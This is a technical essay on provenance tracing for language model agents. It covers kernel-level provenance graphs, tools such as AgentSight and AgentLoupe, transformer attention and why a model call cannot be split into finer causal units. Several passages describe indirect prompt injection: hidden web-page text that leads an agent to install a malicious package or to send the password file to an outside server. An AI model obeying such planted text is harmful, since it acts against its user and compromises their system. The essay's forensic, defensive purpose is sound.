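# Why system provenance treats a language model call as one opaque node

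## What an operating system records when an agent acts

System provenance is the history of a computer's data that its operating system can record, including which programs read or changed a file, what started those programs, and where the data went over the network. Investigators use it after a break-in or serious fault to work back from the damage to its cause. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) traces the term to the art world, where provenance meant the documents on a work's origin and past owners.

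Language model agents add a new kind of step to these histories. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that opens files, fetches web pages and runs commands at the model's request. The operating system records those commands like any others, but the model chose each one after processing a long text that came partly from the user, partly from files and partly from strangers on the internet. The record does not show which part of that text the choice was based on.

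### The provenance graph

Provenance records are usually drawn as a graph. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections), and its edges are the operations that could have passed data between them. A read gives an edge from the file to the process, and a write gives one from the process to the file or socket. When a process creates a child, an operation called fork, an edge runs from parent to child. The exec operation replaces the program that a process is running with another one loaded from disk, so that the program file becomes one of the process's sources. (The arrows here follow the data. Some systems draw them the other way, from result to source.)

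An investigator can search such a graph in two directions. Backward tracing starts from an effect. King and Chen's BackTracker tool, described in *Backtracking Intrusions*, starts from a suspicious file and finds the files and processes that "could have affected" it. Forward tracing starts from a source, such as a leaked document, and finds everything downstream. The searches get large. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a bank with 20,000 machines produces about 70 petabytes of logs a year. Researchers are still looking for ways to prune the backward search. *Minos* (2026), for example, divides the work among four language model agents.

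The "could have" in King and Chen's wording is important because a chain of edges shows only that data could have passed between events. Li and colleagues link two events when the entity acted on in the earlier event is the one acting in the later one, and they note that two events can meet this condition even if no data passed between them. Dependence is a stricter condition. An output depends on an input if changing that input alone could change the output or its probability. A program may read a file and ignore it, and the graph will look the same as if the file had determined the whole output.

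*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, by Bates, Tian and colleagues, describes Linux Provenance Modules, a system that adds more than 170 hooks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A hook is a point where extra code runs. Each hook sits directly after the check that decides whether to allow an operation, so the system records only operations that passed. Bates and colleagues report a slowdown of as little as 2.7%. CamFlow, another Linux system, by Pasquier and colleagues, uses hooks that the kernel already has, which makes it easier to maintain. It slowed unpacking and building a Linux kernel by 2%, a mail-server benchmark by 11% and one database operation by 22%.

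CamFlow also has to deal with loops. A process may read a file, send its contents over a socket, receive an answer and write that answer into the same file. To keep the graph free of cycles, CamFlow creates a new version of a process or file each time data flows into it. Each version is linked to the one before, so the tenth version of a process is connected to everything that flowed into the first nine. Pasquier and colleagues write that at this level "every output will depend on all inputs read so far". By "depend" they mean a link in the graph, and in a long-running program most such links may be false, a problem known as dependency explosion.

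### The agent loop and the place of the model

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program, which is ordinary software on the user's machine, assembles a context and sends it to the model. The context is all the text the model receives for one call, including standing instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier tool calls. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the agent program runs it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. According to Bolin, a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

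In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI designed it this way for speed, so that its servers can reuse earlier computation. A web page that enters the context at the third call is therefore still there at the thirtieth, unless the agent program has compacted the conversation because it grew too long. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter substitute. In current versions of Codex, this substitute includes an encrypted item that represents the model's understanding of the earlier conversation, which the user's machine cannot read.

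When the model runs on the provider's computers, as it usually does, the local kernel records a model call only as the agent program writing encrypted bytes to a socket and reading encrypted bytes back. Some tools also run remotely. Bolin lists a web search tool that comes with OpenAI's interface rather than with Codex, so a page found that way can presumably reach the model without leaving a separate connection in the local graph.

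A model that runs locally appears in the graph as a process, but that process node is not always useful. In llama-server, a widely used program for running local models, one server context holds all active slots, and each slot handles one of several parallel requests, according to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*. One process node may therefore represent many sessions, and the graph then contains a path from a document in one user's session to a reply in another's. Recording threads instead of whole processes would not obviously help. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) added this ability to CamFlow, but CamFlow represents a process's memory as state that its threads share, so paths from different sessions can still join there.

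### An agent installs a package

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads a project file, reads a web page about the error message, then runs a shell command that installs a package called datefix. The test passes. A week later, somebody finds that datefix steals passwords. Installation is risky because installers often run with administrative privileges, as *SIGL* (2020), a study of malicious installers, points out.

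The operating system's record of the session contains roughly these events:

1. The agent program reads the developer's request from the terminal.
2. It starts a child process, which reads the project file and passes the text back through a pipe, a channel between two processes.
3. It opens a connection to a website and reads the page.
4. It writes to the socket of the model provider and reads a reply. (It has also done this after each of the earlier steps.)
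5. It starts a shell, the shell starts the package installer, and the installer downloads datefix over another connection and writes its files to disk.

A backward trace from the datefix files leads through the installer and the shell to the agent program. From there it branches to the terminal, the project file, the website, the model provider, the program's configuration files and the software libraries it loaded at the start. The graph gives all these sources equal weight. If the record is complete, a file that the agent program first opened after starting the shell can be excluded as an input to the decision, but nothing earlier can be excluded by time.

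The model received three texts in the same context before it returned the installation command, and any of them may have led to it. The developer may have written that any new package was fine. The project file may list datefix among the packages needed for testing. The web page may recommend datefix, or may contain hidden text that instructs agents to install it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Whether to repair the project file, block the website or talk to the developer depends on which text led to the installation.

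### Following the agent's marks through files

Agent-Warden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built for this setting, takes the agent as its starting point and follows the effects outward. It runs on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever chosen events occur. Its method is a simple case of labelling. A label, or taint, is a mark of origin, trust or secrecy attached to data and passed on to whatever derives from that data. Agent-Warden has just one label, with the meaning "connected to the monitored agent", and four rules for spreading it:

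- A child process inherits the mark of its parent, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a new program.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark. Renaming the file does not remove it, because the mark belongs to the kernel's internal record of the file (the inode) and not to the name.
- When a process reads from a marked file, the process gets the mark.
- When a marked child process exits, its parent gets the mark.

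Let m(x) be 1 if x carries the mark and 0 if it does not. Each event with source a and destination b sets m(b) to m(a) OR m(b), so marks can spread, and no rule removes them. Agent-Warden applies the read and write rules only after an operation has succeeded and moved some bytes, so it does not add edges for attempts that the kernel refused.

The fourth rule passes the mark from a process to its parent when the process exits, even though the process may not have given its parent any data. In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and had it renamed. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, then launched a small program to read the renamed file. The program got the mark from the file and passed it to the monitoring script on exit, so the log that the monitoring script went on to write was also connected to the agent. An application-level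 tracing tool running on the same workload could not follow the data once it had passed through the file. Agent-Warden does not observe pipes, so without the exit rule it would have missed a result that the program returned to the monitoring script through a pipe.

But marking a parent creates a false link if the parent never looks at its child's output. Cui and colleagues also mention that when the original parent has already exited, the mark may land on a system process such as systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux machines. By the first rule, every service that systemd started afterwards would inherit the mark.

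Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reproduced the expected chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but the test doesn't measure how often the marks mislead in ordinary use, because the researchers had scripted the scenario and knew the right graph beforehand. Agent-Warden adds little overhead. It was tested on a workload that repeated a cycle of process creation, file access and renaming 1,000 times. On an x86-64 machine, the total slowdown was 0.2% for one version and 1.1% for the other, though measurements there varied by more than that from round to round. On a slower ARM machine, it was 3.5% for both. Additional system processor time ranged from 0.6% to 3.7%.

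In the datefix case, this makes it possible to trace forward from the agent reliably. The installed files carry the mark, and so does any program that later reads them, unless a restart or a shortage of memory has cleared the marks. Agent-Warden adds little for tracing backward. It does not record network connections, so the web page is missing from its graph, and Cui and colleagues place prompts and model calls outside its scope. Even if the graph included the page, a single yes-or-no mark could not distinguish it from the project file.

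### Joining the model's replies to system events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to capture the missing text. It starts from what it calls a semantic gap, in which tools inside the agent program record what the model requested but not what a shell command goes on to do, while kernel tools record every operation but not the request behind it. The gap predates agents. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (Alam and Wang, 2021) already describes kernel-level records as hard to interpret because they lack the meaning that operations have for the application.

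AgentSight collects two streams. For the first it places eBPF probes on the functions SSL_read and SSL_write in the encryption library, where traffic to and from the model is still, or again, in plain text. The probes capture the full request, with the context in it, and the full reply. The second stream consists of kernel events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection, which AgentSight filters down to the agent program and its descendants. It then joins the two by three signals:

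- process lineage: the process that acted descends from the agent program;
- time: the action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- matching arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply turns up among the arguments of the system call.

In the example, all three signals would probably link the reply to the installation. The installer is a grandchild of the agent program, it starts a fraction of a second after the reply, and the word "datefix" appears both in the reply and in the installer's arguments. Together these are strong evidence that this reply caused this installation, which the kernel's record alone could not provide. The signals are still heuristics. Everything the agent does shares the same lineage, so lineage alone can't show which reply caused an action. If the developer takes a minute to approve the command, the installer starts outside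 the time window, and only the match on arguments links it to that particular reply.

AgentSight captures the text of the context, so an investigator can open the request and check whether the web page mentions datefix. But the three signals only connect replies to actions, and do not connect any part of the context to the reply. For that, AgentSight sends the joined trace to a second language model, with instructions to judge it as a security analyst would. In one test, an agent was asked to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent ended up sending the system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated goal. The second model was judging plausibility from the log, with no more access to the first model's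 computation than a human analyst would have had. The result also comes from a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no false alarm rate. The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average, over three runs of each.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, object that AgentSight's links break when an action leaves the agent's process tree or comes late. In their example, an agent adds a malicious entry to the system's job scheduler. The scheduler, which does not descend from the agent, runs the entry an hour later. Older whole-system provenance would trace the scheduler's file back to the agent but no further, because there "a whole session is one node". AgentLoupe reads the decrypted traffic as AgentSight does, gives each chain of activity that begins with a new, independent prompt its own number, and propagates that number as a label across processes,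 files and sockets. In two staged attacks, it traced the late action back to the model exchange that had prepared it. Its overhead on three tasks was 4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the labels are wrong.

The numbers divide a session more finely than a process node does, though one number can still cover several model calls (five, in the scheduler test). None of these systems records what happens between the model receiving a context and returning a reply. Logging from inside the agent program does not capture this either. *Agent libOS* (2026), which keeps such logs, claims only to link its records structurally, not to explain why the model chose as it did. With AgentLoupe running, an investigator could trace the files of datefix back to a numbered chain of model calls, and the developer's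 request, the project file and the web page would all be in the context that the model received before it asked for the installation.

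## Why a model call cannot be divided into smaller units

Investigators struggled with processes that have many inputs and outputs long before language model agents existed. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a browser with several tabs open, each receiving data over its own connections. When the browser writes a file, the audit log ties that file to every connection the browser has used so far. If the file turns out to be malware, investigators have to treat every site in every tab as a possible source.

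Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests in a row, reading one input and writing one output for each. If it discards each request before it starts the next, there are 1,000 true links between inputs and outputs. A log that treats the server as one process links each output to every input read so far, which makes 500,500 links. This problem is called dependency explosion, and Lee, Zhang and Xu write in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013) that it makes attack investigations "almost infeasible". Liu, Bao and colleagues point out in *HADES* (2024) that joining the graphs of two machines wherever a network connection exists between them adds many more false links.

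### Execution units in ordinary programs

The usual remedy is to log a program's run in smaller pieces, called execution units. Each unit's outputs are assumed to depend only on that unit's inputs.

Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, finds such slices in compiled programs. Many long-running programs have a central loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again, and BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. According to Alam and Wang, it also looks for the machine instructions that carry data from one unit to another. For the server, each pass contains one input and one output, so only the 1,000 true links remain. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, a dissertation that covers BEEP, reports that BEEP captured the minimal causal graph in every attack case studied.

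ProTracer, a later system, also divides programs at the event loop but writes less to disk. It logs only operations with lasting effects, such as writing a file or sending a packet. For other operations, it passes labels from unit to unit.

One pass through a loop may be much smaller than anything an investigator would recognise as a task, so MPI lets developers mark the data structures that correspond to tasks. Ma's (2017) slides on MPI show the browser Firefox divided by website and the file-sharing program Transmission divided by input file. Developers also have to mark the channels through which the parts communicate (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *autoMPI*). MPI needs the program's source code, and its tool for suggesting annotations finds the data structures but not the variables that identify the current task.

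ProPatrol divides an application's activity into units without needing source code or changes to the program. Milajerdi and colleagues repeat a user action, such as opening a tab or an email, record the system calls each time, and extract the longest sequence common to all the recordings. ProPatrol starts a new unit whenever that sequence appears in the ordinary log. It treats one unit as active at a time and assigns every system call to that unit, which suits a person reading email better than a program doing several things at once. If the recordings have no sequence in common, ProPatrol cannot divide the application. It found the right unit in all five attacks the researchers staged, with an overhead below 2%.

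All this depends on the assumption that *ProTracer* (2016) states for its units: an output depends only on earlier inputs in the same unit. For an output o in a unit U,

sources(o) ⊆ {inputs that U read before o}.

If data passes from one unit to another, for instance through a cache, the logging system must record this as an extra edge. If a unit is too large, false links remain in the graph and waste the investigator's time. Making units too small removes true links, so the investigator may clear the source that caused the damage. HADES divides activity by logon session, but even these boundaries need correcting because Windows sometimes records a new session's activity under an old session's number.

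The assumption is reasonable for a server because, after answering a request, the server no longer uses the variables that held that request. Someone can check this by reading or analysing its code.

### Splitting an agent at its model calls

The agent loop seems well suited to being divided into units. A logger could treat each pass as one unit, and the tools that capture model traffic already record each call separately.

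But each call, as in Codex, receives the earlier conversation again along with the latest tool result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, add that all of it goes in as a single string. If a logger counted only the new message as the input of a unit, the assumption would be false. To make it true, the logger has to count the whole context, and then the input sets are nested:

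In(1) ⊂ In(2) ⊂ In(3) ⊂ …

In the datefix session, the third call produces the installation command, so the command's unit contains all three possible sources: the request, the project file and the web page. In a session of 30 calls, each adding one new text, the units contain 465 links from texts to outputs, the same number as the undivided agent program would have.

Logging by call rules out some possible sources of a reply. It excludes configuration files and software libraries that the agent program read but never placed in a context, and it separates the sessions of users who share a model server. A helper agent that starts with a fresh context has a correspondingly short list of inputs. The model's weights do not normally change between calls, so they cannot carry text from one conversation into another. Reusing stored computation when two contexts begin identically also adds no new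 source.

A logger can't rule out a web page as a source just because the page has left the context, since a model reply based on it or a summary that replaced it may still be there. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *GIF* that later actions of a long-running agent may depend on texts that no longer appear in the immediate context. The logger therefore has to carry the sources of each reply forward with the reply.

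The logger would need a boundary inside the third call to separate the project file from the web page. The agent program does mark where each message begins and whether it came from the user, the model or a tool, but these marks are part of the same string as the messages. They can influence how the model treats a message, and developers train models to follow them, but they don't block information from passing between messages during the computation.

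### What attention does with the context

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers or variations on them. The model program cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every token position, and the updated list is called the hidden state at that position.

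Attention is the operation that moves data between positions. At each layer, the program computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the hidden state at every position. The weight that position i gives to position j is

α(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)  for j ≤ i,

and α(i, j) = 0 for j > i. Here d is the length of a key, and the sum runs over all positions up to i. The formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ α(i, j) v_j. The rule that later positions get a weight of zero makes the attention causal.

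Suppose that position i can attend to three positions, with scores of 2, 0 and −3. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.05, so the weights are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The third position matches badly but still gets some weight, because the exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight rounds to exactly zero if its score is about 104 below the highest. But the scores depend on the text, so nobody can say before the call which weights will round to zero.

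A positive attention weight shows only that a passage could have affected the output, because the values at its positions may be zero or a later step may cancel them. One can try to bound the passage's influence by the size of its weights. A passage can also affect the output through its keys, without using its values. Every weight has the same sum in its denominator, so changing one key changes the weights of all the other positions.

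After the first layer, the hidden state at each position contains data from every earlier position, and each later layer mixes these states again. Data can move from position j to position i directly or through positions between them, with at most one move per layer. In a model with 32 layers, data from a token 100 positions back can reach the present position by about 10³⁰ such routes.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in a model with only causal attention, the hidden state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. The states over the project file therefore contain nothing from the web page, which comes later in the context, but the states over the web page can contain data from the project file and the request. Even if an investigator found that the last position had attended only to the web page, they could not rule out that the project file had influenced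 the output.

### How a reply becomes its own input

At the last position of the context, the program turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities, all greater than zero, as Štorek and colleagues note. The program then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

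It adds this token to the text and repeats the process. If c is the context and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, each token comes from the distribution

P(y_t | c, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

A passage can therefore determine an action through a single early token. If the web page causes the reply to begin with "Install" instead of "Edit", the package name that follows might still come entirely from the project file. An analysis of the tokens in the name would then point to the project file, even though nothing would have been installed without the web page.

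Some models replace part of their attention with operations that need less compute. In a sliding-window layer, for example, each position attends only to the last w positions, including its own, and gives earlier ones a weight of exactly zero. But data can travel further across successive layers, up to 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens in a model with 32 layers and a w of 4,096. Text further back than that can affect the next token only through tokens that the model generated while the text was within reach. Many models also combine sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, and one full-attention layer is enough to connect the last position to the whole context.

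State-space layers keep a running summary of fixed size. A simplified form is s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t, where x_t is the new input and the matrices A_t and B_t control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the input to add. After n more steps, an input's contribution has been multiplied by n of the A matrices. If each of these acted like the number 0.9, the contribution would shrink to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ after 160 steps, and 32-bit arithmetic would round it away when adding it to numbers of ordinary size. A part of the summary with a factor of 1 could keep the input indefinitely. In many recent designs the model computes the factors from the text, so how long a passage's contribution lasts depends on the text. A state-space layer may well lose the contribution of a web page, but not at a fixed point that a logger could use as the boundary of a unit.

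### What injectivity proves about hidden states

A token has many routes by which it could leave a trace in the final state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that it almost always does. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. Their theorem is about the hidden state r(s; θ) at the last position after the final layer, where s is the context and θ are the model's parameters.

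The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum context length and smooth (real-analytic) components. The parameters must start from random values drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

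for all contexts up to the maximum length. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take two different contexts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a density hits with probability zero.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose parameters by hand that separate the contexts. For example, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first token at which they differ.
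3. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the distribution of the parameters, but it cannot squeeze that distribution onto a set of measure zero. Training therefore preserves the result.
4. There are only finitely many pairs of contexts, so the result holds for all of them together.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, meaning two prompts with the same state. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Their algorithm also reconstructed every token of 100 20-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, using the states at all positions and not only the last.

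The theorem's assumptions do not fully hold for real training and hardware. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to smooth optimisers such as Adam but excludes common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision parameter updates. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions in full precision or with hidden activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. The states of the hardest pairs also moved closer together as contexts got longer, which matters for agents, whose contexts are long. In practice, I still expect different contexts to give different states, based more on the tests than on the proof.

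The theorem does not extend to the tokens the model program picks. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows over 16 billion contexts of just two tokens, and greedy decoding maps each of them to one of 128,000 next tokens, so many contexts must share a next token. Two states give identical next-token probabilities only if their logits differ by the same amount for every token. This is presumably rare, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not prove that it never happens.

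Replacing the web page in the datefix session with a cake recipe would almost certainly change the final hidden state, and so would altering one comma in the project file. A test that checks only whether the state changed will therefore flag every text in the context as an influence, and it does not show whether the installation would have gone ahead.

### Defining dependence exactly

Noninterference is the guarantee that changing one class of inputs cannot change one class of outputs. For a model call, let A be the passage in question and B the rest of the context. The call satisfies noninterference from the passage to the output if

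P(y | A, B) = P(y | A′, B)  for all A, A′, B and y.

The output depends on the passage if this equation fails for even one replacement. Noninterference requires the equation to hold for every possible passage and every possible surrounding text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token passage alone has more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible replacements.

Costa and colleagues use the corresponding definition for secrets. A program is noninterfering if, whenever the public data in two stores match before it runs, they also match afterwards. They consider this too restrictive for an agent, because it would in effect forbid any tool that may write public data once another tool may have read secret data. They settle for a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which covers data that tools pass on directly but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. Štorek and colleagues also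 reject noninterference, because any token may weakly affect any later one.

Database researchers reached a similar definition while studying provenance. In *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007), Cheney, Ahmed and Acar colour each part of the input, and the query passes these colours on to parts of the output. A query's colouring is dependency-correct if, for every colour c, inputs that differ only at parts coloured c produce outputs that differ only at parts coloured c. Changing the input at c therefore cannot alter any part of the output that lacks that colour.

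One of their examples is the function

f(x, y) = y if x = 0, and x + 1 otherwise.

Input x has the colour a and input y has the colour b. If x is 0, the result needs both colours, because changing either input can change it. If x is 5, the result is 6 whatever y is, so it needs only a. Putting both colours on every result would also be correct, but as Cheney and colleagues observe, we learn nothing from such a record about how the function behaves. The fewer colours a correct record uses, the more we learn from it. They call a record minimal if removing any colour would make it incorrect.

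Unfortunately, no algorithm can always find the minimal record. The proof uses the known fact that no algorithm can decide, for every two database queries e(x) and e′(x), whether they always give the same result. From two such queries, build a new one:

(e(x) = e′(x)) OR y,

where y is a new true-or-false input. The new query is always true when y is true. It is therefore constant only if it is also true whenever y is false, that is, if e and e′ always agree. A constant result needs no colours, and any other result needs at least one. An algorithm for minimal records would therefore decide whether e and e′ are equivalent, which is impossible.

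This proof does not apply literally to a language model. The model's vocabulary and context length are finite, so in principle one could find the minimal record by trying every context, but there are far too many contexts to do this in practice. A remark that Cheney and colleagues add to the proof is a closer match. They note that finding minimal records is intractable even for plain true-or-false expressions, where every case can in theory be tried.

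For database queries, provenance can be tracked with rules that give correct, though not always minimal, records. The rules use colours to mark the parts of the input that a result may depend on. A constant has no colour, a sum has the colours of everything added, and an "if" has the colours of the condition and of the branch that the query took. These rules can exclude a lot of the input, because a query usually ignores much of it. In one example, a query computes the average weight of the proteins involved in each reaction and returns an impossible negative value. Anyone looking for the error can skip the proteins' names, because the value depends only on the weights and on the identifiers that match proteins to reactions.

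Under the same rules, after one layer the last position of an ordinary transformer carries the colour of every token in the context, because attention adds up the values of all permitted positions and computes each weight from all the keys. Some of these colours may be unnecessary, since the rules miss cancellation. For example, they leave colours on x − x, which is empty whatever the collection x contains. But to remove a colour safely, someone would have to show that replacing the passage it marks with any other would make no difference, and a transformer has no branch or unread field that would make this easy to see.

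### The conservative propagation rule

The remaining option is to give every output all the labels in the context. If a model call receives texts x₁, …, x_n with labels ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(x_n), its output y gets

ℓ(y) = ℓ(x₁) ⊔ ℓ(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(x_n).

The symbol ⊔ is the join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of the labels it combines. If the labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", one untrusted text makes the output untrusted. If the labels list possible sources, the join is the union of the lists. If they list permitted readers, the join is the intersection. For example, if Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Clara may read another, only Ben may read a reply based on both.

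Costa and colleagues build this rule into a basic planner, the program that decides when to call the model and when to run a tool. The planner keeps one label for the whole conversation. Whenever a message arrives, it joins the message's label to the conversation's label:

new conversation label = old conversation label ⊔ label of the message.

The model's reply inherits the labels of the conversation and of the tool descriptions sent with it, and a tool call inherits the label of the reply that contains it. The tool's result then receives the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Costa and colleagues describe this rule as sound but possibly too conservative. They then build a more elaborate planner, FIDES, that hides some texts from the model.

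In the datefix session, the conversation label starts as {request}, becomes {request, project file} and then {request, project file, web page}. The installation command's label includes all three sources, as does the label of everything the agent does later in the conversation, because a join never removes a source. The rule is sound because, apart from random choices, the reply is a function of the context and the model, so changing a text cannot change the reply unless that text entered the context or contributed to something in it. The rule works only if the log contains the complete context, including any tool descriptions and any text that the provider adds.

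### When a passage changes the odds but not the choice

Suppose that just before the package name, only two tokens have a noticeable probability: one that begins "datefix" and one that begins the name of some other package. The logit of the datefix token is higher by 4.0. With two candidates, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.0)) = 0.982.

Now the investigator deletes the web page from the context and runs the call again. The gap falls to 3.7, and the probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−3.7)) = 0.976. Greedy decoding picks datefix both times. Whether the token depended on the web page turns on what one asks:

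| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does greedy decoding pick a different token without the page? | No |
| Does the probability of datefix change at all? | Yes, by 0.006 |
| Does it change by more than 0.01? | No |
| Does a sampled token change, if both runs use the same random number? | In about 6 of 1,000 runs |
| Could a different page have changed the greedy choice? | The test cannot tell |

A developer who uses greedy decoding can reasonably say that deleting the page would not have prevented this installation. Under noninterference, the page still counts as an influence because it changed the probabilities. A threshold of 0.01 would exclude it, but that threshold is arbitrary, and the probability of the other package rose by a third, from 0.018 to 0.024. Štorek and colleagues instead estimate how many bits of information about small changes to a passage reach the output, though anyone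 who acts on the estimate still needs a threshold.

If the gap had started at 0.2, the same fall of 0.3 would have brought it to −0.1, and greedy decoding would have picked the other package. Small shifts also accumulate over a reply. If the probability of each of 100 tokens fell from 0.982 to 0.976, the probability of producing exactly that reply would drop from about 16% to 9%.

The last row of the table is the hardest to settle because deleting the page tests only one replacement, an empty page. A page that warned against datefix might have reversed the choice. If so, the greedy output depends on the page under the definition, even though deleting it had no visible effect. Conservative propagation puts the page's label on the installation command in all these cases, whether the page moved the logit gap by 0.3 or by 30.

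## What an investigator loses and keeps under conservative propagation

Suppose a developer gives an agent a list of 30 web pages, each about a different software library, and asks it to read each page and run the update command it recommends before moving to the next. Everything stays in the agent's context, so under conservative propagation each command carries the labels of all the pages read so far. This makes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 links from pages to commands.

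If each command used only the page just before it, 30 of these links are true and 435 are false:

| Trace | Result from the record | True results |
|---|---|---|
| All links from pages to commands | 465 | 30 |
| Backward from command 30 | 30 pages | 1 |
| Forward from page 5 | 26 commands | 1 |

A session of n steps has n(n + 1)/2 links, so the true share is 2/(n + 1), or 6.5% after 30 steps and 0.7% after 300.

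In the example, the developer's list fixes the order of the pages, so no page affects which one comes next. When an agent chooses its own reading, an early page can affect a late command by leading the agent to the page that recommends it. If the developer had asked for one final command that used all 30 pages, every link to that command would be true, but the links would look the same as they do in the example.

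### Files, memories and sub-agents

Labels outlast a session when the agent stores something. If it ends the session by writing notes to a file, the file gets all 30 labels, even if the notes only discuss page 30. Suppose the agent then reads the notes in a new session and works through 30 new pages. Each of its commands carries the 30 old labels as well as the new ones, which makes 30 × 30 + 465 = 1,365 links. If the agent updates the notes at the end of every session, ten sessions produce 45,150 links, the same number as one session of 300 steps, compared with 4,650 without the notes.

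Labelling each line of the notes file separately would help only until the agent loads the whole file into a context, where the labels join again.

Some agent programs also save short memories and insert them into later contexts. In the datefix session, the agent might save the sentence "use datefix for date tests". A month later, it installs datefix in another project without opening the web page again. If the memory store keeps labels, a backward trace from the second installation leads to the memory, and from there to the original request, project file and web page. An investigator who checked only what the agent read in the second session would miss all three. However, every other call that receives the memory also gets the same three labels, whatever its task.

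A sub-agent is a separate model session that an agent starts for part of its work. It begins with a fresh context, but the first agent's model wrote its instructions, so they carry the labels of everything that model had received. Suppose the agent has read 10 pages when it starts three sub-agents, and each of them reads 20 more. Each sub-agent's commands carry up to 30 labels. Once the three reports come back, the first agent's next command carries 10 + 3 × 20 = 70 labels, although its context contains only 10 pages and three reports. The split still helps the investigator a little, because pages one sub-agent read cannot have affected another's commands unless the two exchanged data, for example through a shared file.

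### How large a graph an analyst can use

Saito (2025), in *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance*, notes that provenance graphs can exceed a million edges. Saito cites a survey of technical managers responsible for endpoint detection products, which watch individual computers for attacks. The managers wanted graphs of about 10 to 100 edges because of their analysts' workload.

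The 30-page session passes 100 links at step 14. The graph has fewer links if each model call gets its own node: 30 from pages to calls, 29 between consecutive calls and 30 from calls to commands, or 89 in total. This is within the managers' limit, but anyone who traces back from command 30 still reaches all 30 pages.

Analysts are also short of time. Rao's survey of tools for investigating attacks, *After the Breach* (2024), gives 15 minutes as an example of the time an analyst has for each alert. That allows 30 seconds for each of 30 pages, or three seconds for each of the 300 pages that ten sessions with shared notes would accumulate. *Are we there yet?* (2023), a study of industry views, found that commercial endpoint products made little use of provenance techniques. Data from these products may also leave analysts with more false links. Chittal (2026) rebuilt whole-system provenance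 from the products' event streams, modelling every possible flow, and got more false links than in ordinary whole-system graphs.

Several tools are designed to shrink the search. Saito's method removes frequent patterns of harmless activity, which reduced the search space by up to 52% in tests. A graph of a million edges would still have hundreds of thousands left after a cut of that size. Among the tools that Rao describes, PrioTracker ranks events partly by how rare they are compared with normal activity on 150 computers, while Morse lets labels fade as data passes through programs it classifies as harmless. Ranking is safer for an agent's record because it keeps every candidate. An analyst might sensibly start with the most unusual of the 30 websites, but its rarity doesn't show that the model used it.

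### What one label for the whole action leaves out

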